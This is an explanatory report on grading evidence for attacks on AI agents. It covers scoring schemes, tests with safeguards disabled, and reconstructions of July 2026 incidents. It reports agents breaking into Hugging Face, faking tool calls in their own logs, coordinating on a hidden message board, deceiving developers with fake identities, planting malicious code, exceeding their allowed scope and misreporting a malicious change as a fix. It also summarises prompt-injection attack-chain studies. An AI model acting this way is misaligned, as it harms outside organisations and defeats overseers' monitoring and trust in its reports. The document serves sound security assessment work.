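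HANSARD is stricter about an agent's explanations. Like the survey of agent traces by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, it treats stated reasoning as model output and does not infer that this reasoning caused the agent's actions. Sardianos and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' stated reasons didn't match what had influenced their behaviour. Their design requires any claim about causes to be supported by replays with the suspected cause removed, much like the control runs in step 2. HANSARD assigns each finding to one of four tiers.

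| Tier | Basis | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A story that fits the trace | Ideas to investigate |
| E1 | A sealed record from one recorder, with proof that it is complete and unaltered | A description of what the record contains |
| E2 | The same, plus replays | A claim about what caused the harm |
| E3 | The same, plus independent recorders in different organisations | A claim that names a responsible party |

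If an organisation hasn't set up sealed recording before an incident, no finding about that incident can rise above E0. On this scale, the operator's ordinary mail log wouldn't count as evidence. That may suit an investigator who has to name a culprit, but it seems too strict for a security assessment, where a weak log is still useful if the finding explains why it is weak.

Self-reports can still provide leads. If the assistant mentions an export tool that isn't in the assessor's inventory, the assessor should look for it. A reassuring answer is less useful. iTnews reports that in one of the July 2026 runs, an agent replaced the malicious part of its code with a new version while publicly claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake.

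### Tests with the safeguards switched off

A developer can also cooperate by supplying a special configuration of its product for testing. On 28 September 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. AISI had tested the OpenAI model before its release, with the developer's cyber classifiers (filters designed to block hacking activity) switched off.

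Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports results from a security test with a limited scope. In 29.2% of runs, Astra also completed a supply-chain attack outside that scope, planting malicious code in software that others rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive simulated developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to specify that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

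The news report doesn't give the counts, but the percentages would fit 14 and 3 successes in 48 runs of each model. If that guess is right, the 95% interval around Astra's rate is about 18% to 43%, and the p-value for the difference from Sol is about 0.006, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The rate also depends on how AISI set up the simulation. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A plain "no" might have produced a lower rate. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra had also received a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the attack.

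Switching the classifiers off makes sense because it allows testers to measure a model's underlying capability, as OpenAI explained in its account of an earlier AISI test. With the classifiers on, a blocked run gives little information about what the model would have done next. But figures obtained with the classifiers off describe the model without one of the released product's protections. They are good evidence that Astra can behave this way in the simulation when the classifiers don't intervene, and that it did so more often than two older models, but they don't establish how often a customer's copy would do it. To work that out, AISI would need to know how often the classifiers stop these particular attacks. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour, but this doesn't establish how often they succeed.

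AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation. This could bias the result, because a model might behave better if it expects an evaluation, or worse if it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

OpenAI's own evidence seems to conflict with AISI's. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both AISI's and OpenAI's results could be correct, since most internal coding tasks probably offer little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI's simulation created an opportunity to do so. But outsiders can't inspect the internal tasks, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the comparison. OpenAI also acknowledges in the system card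 that models' awareness of being evaluated limits its alignment tests.

AISI has no product to sell, but it depends on developers for access to models before release. OpenAI describes its agreements with AISI and CAISI as voluntary, so it could presumably narrow or end the access. An evaluator who wants to keep that access has a reason to avoid offending the developer. AISI published an unfavourable result, which is some evidence that it didn't give in to this pressure here. AISI may also have to take the developer's word that the model it tested is the one customers later receive.

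Zero Energy raises the same question about what a result applies to. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% lower bound on its success rate under those conditions is about 78%. But the conditions favoured the attacker. In addition to the router error, the network had no human defenders, one of Windows' protections for stored credentials was off, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Yet Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards its results as the models' minimum capability, because better tools or a larger budget might improve them. The test can therefore overstate the danger of the public product while understating the model's capability.

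The support assistant's operator could switch off the filter on the test copy to let the assessor see whether the assistant tries to email a dummy billing record to an outsider. A successful run would show that the assistant can complete the path without the filter. The assessor would still need to test the filter itself.

### When missing evidence lowers a score

The survey by Neelou and colleagues uses the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a scoring system from the security vendor Adversa AI. The survey's three lead authors are affiliated with Adversa, although it also lists contributors from other organisations. Neelou and colleagues describe the survey as independent and vendor-neutral, but Adversa sells AI security and so has an interest in showing that agents are poorly defended.

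The survey's best-known claim is that 83% of claimed agent defences aren't publicly verifiable. The figure is a share of the defence credits that AIRQ assigned, only 17% of which rest on public evidence, such as published research, inspectable code or documented compliance. Many of the defences behind the other 83% may work well, and an assessor with access to a product might be able to verify some of them in an afternoon.

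Adversa AI gives each agent a score from 0 to 3 for each of five kinds of defence: input checks, isolation, control over actions, output checks and monitoring. The available evidence limits each score. Public evidence allows up to 3 points, technical documentation from the vendor up to 2, and inference from the architecture up to 1. A defence with no evidence scores 0. (The methodology also says elsewhere that closed-source agents with strong but unverifiable controls can't score above 1, which conflicts with the limit of 2 for documented controls.)

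The overall score is

AIRQ = B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5)

where A is the agent's exposure to attack, B is the damage a compromised agent could cause, and D is the sum of the five defence scores. A higher result is better. Take an agent with A = 5, B = 6 and five excellent defences.

| Best evidence for all five defences | D | AIRQ score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence | 15 | 9.4 | "Fortified Leaders" |
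| Vendor's technical documentation | 10 | 7.3 | "Fortified Leaders" |
| Inference from architecture | 5 | 5.1 | "Exposed Giants" |
| None | 0 | 3.0 | "Exposed Giants" |

The agent and its defences are the same in every row, but changing only the evidence moves the agent from the best category to one that Neelou and colleagues describe as the highest priority for repair.

Missing evidence has the opposite effect on the exposure score. Published research on attacks against an agent adds 0.5 to 2 points to the relevant factor, while an absence of research adds nothing, so an unstudied agent can appear less exposed than a closely studied one. Neelou and colleagues advise readers to "Read a clean record as unexamined, not safe", but the formula doesn't make that adjustment.

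Reasonable arguments support the penalty on defences. A buyer has to choose using the information available, and the vendor is usually in the best position to supply more. A low score gives the vendor a reason to publish tests or open its code. Adversa acknowledges that the rule penalises strong but closed defences "by design".

As a measure of danger, however, the score does not distinguish weak defences from those with little evidence behind them. A total of 5 could describe five mediocre defences that have been thoroughly tested or five excellent ones that nobody outside the company has seen. A buyer who relied on it might replace a strong closed product with a weaker open one. Reporting the defence's apparent strength and the quality of the evidence as separate values would be more informative. The distinction matters for the support assistant because someone has to test an untested filter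 but build a missing one.

Adversa's rules for conflicting sources are also questionable, because they rank vendor documentation and official vulnerability registries above independent security laboratories. This ranking makes sense for basic facts, such as which tools a product includes. But if a vendor states in its manual that a filter works and a laboratory shows that it fails, the laboratory's result should normally carry more weight. The agent profiles are another possible source of error, because an automated AI pipeline produces them and people review the flagged outputs before approving the final set.

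### What to request for step 4

The operator's statement that "a filter prevents this" ranks last, and its meaning is unclear. The assistant answers customers by email, and customers normally have outside addresses, so the filter presumably allows some mail to outside addresses. If it allows replies to whoever filed the ticket, it would also allow a reply to the attacker. The operator could be sincere, and right about every other outside address, while the attack path remained open.

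The assessor can work up the ranking from there:

1. Ask which addresses the filter blocks, what exceptions it has, and how the person answering knows.
2. Obtain the rules from the live settings, with the date of export, and preferably watch the operator export them. Check whether the email tool has any route around the filter.
3. Obtain a complete mail log for a fixed period, including delivered messages. If privacy prevents this, the operator can remove the contents and customer names and leave the time, the tool, the result and a code that shows whether the recipient had filed the ticket.
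4. Send harmless messages through the email tool to three mailboxes that the assessor controls. One has an address that the rules explicitly allow, one has an unrelated outside address, and one has the address that filed the ticket.

The allowed message is a positive control, because a broken mail system would also leave the other two mailboxes empty. If the allowed message arrives and the log records that the filter refused the other two messages, the assessor has observed the filter block both kinds of recipient. If the message to the ticket's sender arrives, the assessor has observed an open route to the attacker.

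An operator may refuse some of these requests for ordinary reasons, such as customers' privacy or the cost of preparing a log. A refusal is therefore only weak evidence that the filter doesn't work, but it leaves the assessor with less to check. Until the assessor makes these requests, the entry for step 4 should note beside the operator's statement that the operator gave no basis for it and supplied no list of exceptions.

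## How two incidents of July 2026 were reconstructed

In July 2026, AI agents under test acted against real organisations in two incidents. In the first, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the second, agents that AISI was testing tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. Investigators had a good deal of evidence, but no single party saw everything, and much of the public record comes from the organisations that ran the agents.

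### What Hugging Face saw and what it guessed

Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what the company observed in its own systems. A malicious dataset ran code on a processing machine, and the intruder then took credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company analysed the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events with an open-weight AI model on its own machines, because the commercial models it tried first refused to handle attack material.

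The disclosure also contains inferences. Hugging Face correctly concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. It did not know which model the agents used and suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both suggestions were wrong, since most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model inside OpenAI and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers switched off for testing. The logs recorded the attacker's actions in detail but contained little evidence of whose agents they were.

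Hugging Face "found no evidence" that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets. The strength of that finding depends on how thoroughly the company looked. It also reported that it had verified its published software packages as clean, which is a stronger claim because it refers to a completed check.

### What only OpenAI could supply

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced on 21 July, five days after the disclosure, that its models were responsible. OpenAI explains in its technical report of 26 August that it noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. It contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials and concluded the next day that the activity was probably connected to the break-in. Reconstructing the full incident required both Hugging Face's logs of the attack and OpenAI's records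 of the agents.

Hugging Face's evidence of the attacker's identity was therefore cooperatively supplied by OpenAI. The attribution is believable partly because companies rarely admit to break-ins they didn't commit. That argument is slightly weaker here than usual, because describing a model as dangerous also advertises its capabilities. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the July incidents were a publicity stunt. But Hugging Face had detected and logged the intrusion before OpenAI said anything, so OpenAI can't have invented the intrusion.

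OpenAI also reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face can compare these claims with its own logs, but nobody outside OpenAI can similarly check OpenAI's statement that its own customers' data was unaffected.

Some of the supplied claims are embarrassing to OpenAI, which makes them easier to believe. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using an internal software store as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. But OpenAI also says that in early July the message board's existence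 was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. Some staff already knew about the board, so this claim is about whether anyone had told those leaders, and an outsider would need internal messages or interviews to check it.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour and published a joint report on 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). A post with the same title on Redwood's site (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the same work, so citing METR and Redwood as two confirmations counts one investigation twice.

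OpenAI gave the researchers unusual access:

- six days at its offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August;
- about 1,300 transcripts, each with an agent's actions and its unedited reasoning;
- a copy of the 1.2 million message-board entries that appeared to be communication between agents;
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers;
- about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for analysis.

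METR took no payment. The investigators could request datasets but couldn't query OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. OpenAI had deactivated the main research model, so the investigators couldn't replay its decisions with one element removed, as the assessor did with the hidden text in step 2.

OpenAI, the company under investigation, also controlled important parts of the process. It chose the dates to cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the quality of the company's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and it limited the published version to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except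 where they note it. They also disclose that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their findings.

### How a selected set of transcripts fell short

At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete the set was, they drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

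OpenAI then ran a simple text search for the board's address and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, although they couldn't find the exact action for six of them. They conclude that these agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The 95% Wilson interval for 99 in 100 runs from 94.6% to 99.8%, so their wording is slightly stronger than this sample supports on its own.

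The investigators also learned from the fuller set that agents had successfully faked some of the tool calls in their own transcripts. The first set missed this, but OpenAI need not have hidden anything, because it had searched for signs of intrusion. This is the practical reason for ranking raw logs above selected extracts. An assessor could test an extract from the support assistant's mail log in the same way, by choosing random messages from another source, such as a receiving mailbox, and looking for them in the extract.

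OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues both published reports on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published, and the two don't always match. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues describe an agent finding two working ones that day. Both probably refer to the same discovery. The mismatch casts some doubt on the exact number, but it also suggests that neither side simply copied the other.

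### Where the three main counts come from

The incident's best-known figures are about 1,200 agents on the message board, over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. All three come from records that OpenAI supplied, but the methods used to produce them differ.

The first figure comes from the text search, which matched 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with the transcripts could repeat the search. A match shows only that the board's address appears in a transcript, so the search doesn't distinguish active members from agents that only read the messages.

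For the second incident, Wijk and colleagues identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They estimate that the entries they couldn't classify contain a few thousand more messages and a few hundred more files. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it and could in principle have deleted or rewritten entries. The investigators found attempts to do this but none that succeeded. They consider serious tampering unlikely but have not ruled it out.

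The figure of 700 is the least direct. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and flagged agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped the attack, for example by searching for exposed credentials. An agent could therefore count as an attacker without touching Hugging Face's systems. The figure also depends on the AI judge's error rates.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. The investigators used it because there was far too much material to read in six days, but they found that its analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was analyzing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't mention that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis, but they aren't confident they would have detected any.

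The transcripts also have weaknesses, because the agents had learned to write to the log of tool calls, which an assessor normally treats as observations. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain faked tool calls, in which the log shows one command but the agent ran another. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but their search missed some cases they already knew about, including one by the agent that started the message board, so the 7% is best read as a minimum.

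The investigators inferred some of the timing because the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. They estimated when individual actions occurred from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Activity dropped sharply early on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face cut off access. According to Wijk and colleagues, the transcripts show that a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs, although the investigators don't know why it did so. Someone with only Hugging Face's logs might have credited the company's defences for the drop.

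### Why the agents attacked

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to capture a flag. According to the joint report, the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the test, and less by a search for answer keys. In early coverage, by contrast, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and The Decoder wrote that they wanted to steal solutions.

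The order of events best supports this reading. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. They therefore had little to gain from stealing an answer and a great deal to gain from learning how the scorer worked.

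The evidence from the agents' stated reasoning is weaker. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
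| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick one main motive for each agent, it classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. This fits the claim that the agents were "primarily" interested in the scorer, but 89 of them showed interest in solutions or earlier attempts, so it doesn't follow that the agents didn't care about answers. The labels are also one AI model's reading of what other models wrote about themselves, and the investigators had no time to check them in detail. With the research model available, the investigators could have told some agents how the scorer really worked and seen whether those agents still joined the attack.

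Other accounts have also become more careful. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a later edit to the public record replaced firm wording about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections, and argues that such corrections are a good sign as long as they are dated and open.

### When the investigator is also the subject

In the second incident, AISI investigated its own test. It had run cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept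 malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. Staff checked the agent's actions, found the malicious code change, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. The activity had begun three days before the alert, and AISI had not been monitoring the runs themselves. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, AISI might have found out much later.

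The counts don't give a reliable rate. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) contained unsanctioned actions, but most of those actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. The runs also weren't independent trials, because that effort left public instructions and reusable accounts that agents in later runs found and used.

According to AISI, a mistake in the prompt led the agent in some runs to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the limits. This may have encouraged it to break them, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also broke the limits in other runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI can't yet establish when the agent understood that its targets were real, and describes the evidence as mixed.

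AISI observed the actions in its own records. For everyone else, the evidence is cooperatively supplied, except where an action left traces outside AISI. AISI reports that GitHub confirmed violations of its terms of service, the maintainer caught the malicious code, and a member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment. These outsiders can confirm particular events, but not that there were only 19 actions or that the other 112 runs were clean. AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind, which was sensible but leaves less for others to inspect. AISI planned an independent review by METR, but the two were still discussing its scope when AISI published.

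The claim of no harm is similarly limited. According to the technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, no real-world harm resulted "to the best of our knowledge". Anthropic's experience is a reason to keep that qualification. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* recounts that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation sessions for similar incidents and reported three, then later found a fourth among sessions the review had left out. It concludes that a review that finds no incidents is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that its records were complete and its search sensitive enough.

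### Grading the claims from A to C

The same paper grades incident claims on the scale introduced earlier: A for primary evidence such as a party's own statement or a technical report, B for attributed press reporting, and C for unverified synthesis and inference. A level C claim can't establish a fact, though it can prompt a question.

The scheme is partly a defence against what the paper calls *source laundering*. An AI-generated answer may put a publisher's name next to a paragraph without indicating which sentence the publisher supports, so readers assume the source backs all of it. The paper examines one such answer about the Hugging Face break-in. The broad outline was right, but the phrase "acted independently" obscured the shared infrastructure and repeated runs that made the attack possible, and the claims about exact totals and named laws needed their own sources. The paper therefore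 requires a traceable source for each claim, with a stable address and a date, and keeps observed facts apart from interpretation.

People can make the same mistake without an AI system. In its technical report, OpenAI credits the security company CrowdStrike only with validating "key findings". The METR and Redwood investigation's scope did not include confirming OpenAI's report. But the report mentions all three organisations near its start, so a hurried reader might conclude that they had all verified it. Wijk and colleagues also relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the break-in, so citing METR for those details repeats the companies' account, even though METR appears to be a more independent source.

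The scheme works less well for a company's statements about itself. OpenAI's statement that its customers' data was unaffected is level A because OpenAI was a party to the incident. The agents also used an exposed test environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, as a staging ground, and Modal's chief technology officer confirmed this to Reuters, as Willison (2026) records. This is outside confirmation of one step in the attack, but it is only level B because it reached the public through the press. The officer's further claim that Modal's own platform was not compromised is less independent because Modal benefits from it.

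Google's case has the same problem. Google told reporters that its Gemini model had accessed three real organisations' systems during a test and had stopped each time. These statements are level B because they come from press reports. They would become level A if Google posted them on its own website, even though nobody would have checked them further. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* treats the details of this case as provisional. It also acknowledges that participants wrote much of the public record, so it doesn't claim forensic independence. But this caution comes from the author's judgement, because the levels don't record independence.

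A third difficulty is that some claims fit two levels. The figure of 700 attackers appears in a technical report, which makes it level A, but it is an inference, which suggests level C. It makes more sense to use the letter to record where a claim was published, and to state separately how it is known and who else has confirmed it. The table does this for the main claims, with labels naming the party that observed, inferred or supplied each one.

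| Claim | Label | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder ran code at Hugging Face and took credentials | Observed by Hugging Face | OpenAI's report describes the same intrusion from the agents' side |
| An autonomous agent system ran the attack | Inferred by Hugging Face | OpenAI's announcement and the transcripts METR read |
| The agents were OpenAI's | Cooperatively supplied by OpenAI | METR read transcripts of the agents, also supplied by OpenAI |
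| Agents ran code on 41 workers and took four repositories | Cooperatively supplied by OpenAI | Hugging Face can check its logs; METR did not assess the extent of the break-in |
| Agents used a Modal customer's test environment | Cooperatively supplied by OpenAI | Confirmed by Modal |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | Counted by text search in transcripts OpenAI supplied | METR traced 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the set |
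| They sent over 70,000 messages and files | Counted, with a small estimated part, in a copy OpenAI supplied | None from outside OpenAI's records |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Inferred by an AI classifier from supplied transcripts | No separate count |
| The agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer | Inferred by METR and Redwood from supplied transcripts | They could already calculate the flags; early press accounts differ |
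| OpenAI's customer data was unaffected | Cooperatively supplied by OpenAI | None; outside METR's scope |
| AISI's agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Observed by AISI, and cooperatively supplied to everyone else | GitHub and the maintainer can confirm some actions, but not the total |
| AISI's incident caused no real-world harm | Inferred by AISI from finding none | None when AISI published |

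## From labelled steps to confidence in the whole path

Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in knew that an attack had happened and had to work out how. The support assistant's assessor has some evidence about each of the four steps and has to work out whether the whole attack would succeed, because nobody has seen a hostile ticket lead to a billing record reaching an outsider's mailbox.

### Matsuoka's evidence levels

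*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, by the computer scientist Satoshi Matsuoka, grades the evidence for each edge of an attack path separately.

| Level | What it takes |
|---|---|
| A | Researchers deliberately built the attack mechanism and measured it under controlled conditions |
| B | An unmodified real system or released product showed the behaviour, but nobody has established malicious intent or how common it is |
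| C | The mechanism caused a confirmed incident outside the laboratory, or a deployed component proved to be malicious |
| D | Somebody asserted a capability or motive without a reproducible observation |

Level C is the strongest evidence that an attack happens in practice, so the letters don't run from best to worst. They are unrelated to the A to C grades for incident claims described earlier.

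Matsuoka's rule is that the levels "do not compose upward". Evidence for every edge establishes componentwise feasibility, meaning that each step can work somewhere, under some conditions, but not that the whole path has ever occurred. A path whose edges are all at level C reaches level C only if one real event passed through all its defining steps and the evidence shows which part of the system caused the result. A path made of level A edges likewise remains a constructed scenario until a single observation covers the whole path.

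Matsuoka applies the rule to a hypothetical attack in which many organisations' agents carry the same dormant instruction and later act on it together. He lists seven conditions for the attack, with the best published evidence for each and what is still missing. Laboratory studies had demonstrated many of the mechanisms, and some had appeared in real incidents. In one incident, an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, but a syntax error stopped it from running. The incident is level C evidence that such an instruction can reach users, but it is not evidence that the instruction would have succeeded. In the sources he reviewed, up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no event that followed the whole path. He therefore calls each component of the scenario credible but does not predict that the attack will happen. He also declines to multiply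 the studies' success rates because they come from incompatible settings.

The levels fit the support assistant less well. Step 2 would be at level A or B, depending on whether a test copy counts as a real system. Step 3 would probably be at level D with pure speculation, even though anyone with access can read the permissions. Step 4 has no place on the scale, because the scale grades evidence for an attack and the operator's statement is evidence against one. The assessor hasn't yet established componentwise feasibility, because nothing shows that a message can get past the filter.

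### Why working steps may not make a working path

The conditions of one step's test may not hold when the step is part of the full path. Step 2's 6 successes in 20 trials came from a test of only whether the assistant would copy a line into the ticket's notes. The full attack needs the assistant to look up a billing record and email it to a stranger, which a model may refuse much more often.

Each step also has to leave behind whatever the next one needs. The assistant must still be following the hidden instruction after the lookup, and must still have the record when it writes the email. *SynChain* (2026), which studies attacks on agents that operate computers, describes this with a simple formula. If the first link works with probability η, and its effect survives each later handover with probability γ, a chain of n links succeeds with probability

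η × γⁿ⁻¹

With invented values of 90% for η and 70% for γ, a chain of three links succeeds 44% of the time and a chain of five succeeds 22% of the time. According to the paper, success collapsed beyond three links in all three agent frameworks tested. A constant survival rate would produce a steady decline, so a sudden drop after three links would suggest that something else changes in longer chains.

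Defences can also interact. An outgoing check for billing data addressed to an outsider would not be triggered when the lookup or the email tool is tested alone, but it would stop the complete attack. Or the mail filter might let through anything that an earlier scanner has marked as clean, so that two defences that work separately could leave a gap when combined. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against agents and recommends tracing the complete path from the attacker's content to the privileged action. The sources linked a specific safeguard to a specific attack in 660 cases, but tested the safeguard against the attack in only 278, and found strong protection in 32. There is presumably even less evidence about combinations of safeguards.

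A joined path can also work better than tests of its parts would suggest. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) spreads an unwanted goal across several skills, which are reusable instructions that an agent loads for a task. The full chain succeeded in 84.3% of attempts on GPT-5.4. The success rate was 3.5% when one skill stated the goal outright, and 17.4% when one skill contained all the task and attack instructions. An assessor who had tested only the outright statement would have concluded that the agent resisted the goal.

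### Whether a path exists and how often it works

As with a single step, one success shows that a whole path is usable but not how often attempts would succeed. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) analysed attacks that participants in a public challenge had submitted against an email assistant. Microsoft released the data, which include 370,724 submissions from the first phase.

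| Stage | Share of submissions |
|---|---|
| The assistant retrieved the hostile email | 97.74% |
| The email got past the defence | 50.62% |
| The assistant called a tool | 11.11% |
| The attack fully succeeded | 0.814% |

About 3,000 submissions succeeded, so the path certainly exists, but more than 99% of attempts failed. A finding should report both facts.

The stages in the table also aren't quite nested, because most of the tool calls apparently came from emails that the defence had detected. Over both phases, about 50% of submissions got past the defence and about 10% triggered a tool call, which suggests that 20% of the emails that got past the defence also triggered a tool call. But in Hashmi and colleagues' breakdown of outcomes, only about 1.7% of submissions did both, so the true share is nearer 3.5%. Anyone who divides one stage's rate by an earlier stage's should first check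 that every attempt counted at the later stage also passed the earlier one.

The opposite mistake is to treat evidence that an attack can succeed as evidence of how often it does. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) reports that, of the attacks planned against two coding agents, 505 of 837 on Claude Code and 765 of 1,016 on Codex succeeded at least once. The paper cautions against treating these as success rates, partly because the number of permitted attempts varied. An attack that worked once in many tries counts the same as one that worked every time. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) likewise separates how often an attacker gets hostile text stored from how often the agent then acts on it. In one study it cites, these rates were 95% and 70%.

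### The operator's statement and a test message

Whether the support assistant's path exists depends mainly on steps 3 and 4, since the assessor has seen the first two work. The probabilities below are invented. Step 3 gets 90% because the permissions are clear but nobody has checked how the lookup tool uses them. "Absent" means that no filter would block email from the tool to the attacker's mailbox, so a filter with an exception that the attacker can use counts as absent.

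1. Before hearing from the operator, the assessor gives a 50% chance that the filter is absent.
2. The operator says that a filter prevents the attack. Suppose operators say this 95% of the time when the filter works and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The chance of absence becomes 0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 30%.
3. The assessor sends a harmless message to an outside mailbox under the conditions the attacker would face, and it arrives. Suppose this happens 98% of the time without a filter and 2% of the time with one. The chance of absence becomes 0.296 × 0.98 / (0.296 × 0.98 + 0.704 × 0.02), or about 95%.
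4. If steps 3 and 4 are independent, the chance that the path exists is their product. It was about 27% after the operator's statement and is about 86% after the message arrives.

Had the message failed to arrive, the chance that the path exists would have dropped below 1%.

The 40% is the hardest of these numbers to defend. If operators without a working filter claimed to have one 80% of the time, the chance that there was no working filter would be 46% after the statement, instead of 30%. But once the message arrived, that chance would be 98% instead of 95%. The test is so much stronger evidence than the statement that a poor guess about operators' honesty hardly affects the final answer.

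The calculation omits the possibility that the steps work separately but fail together. If the assessor gives them an 80% chance of fitting together, the 27% becomes 21% and the 86% becomes 69%. Only an end-to-end test can do much to reduce the uncertainty about whether they fit together.

These percentages concern existence, so combining them with a success rate needs care. Before the test message, a single hostile ticket has about an 8% chance of success, which is the 27% chance that the path exists times the 30% success rate for step 2. Ten tickets have about a 26% chance of at least one success, because the attacker will almost certainly get through if the path exists and never will if it doesn't. Treating the 8% as an independent chance for each ticket would give 57%, which is too high because a working filter would block all ten.

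A single percentage also can't distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence. The initial 50% meant that the assessor knew nothing about the filter, but ten conflicting tests might produce the same number. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) divides each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and carries all three through the argument. This gives more information but requires more invented inputs. In a NASA memorandum, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that they can give implausible results. They wanted further validation before anyone used such methods to justify putting a critical system into service. For the support assistant, the calculation is most useful for comparing how much each piece of evidence would change the answer.

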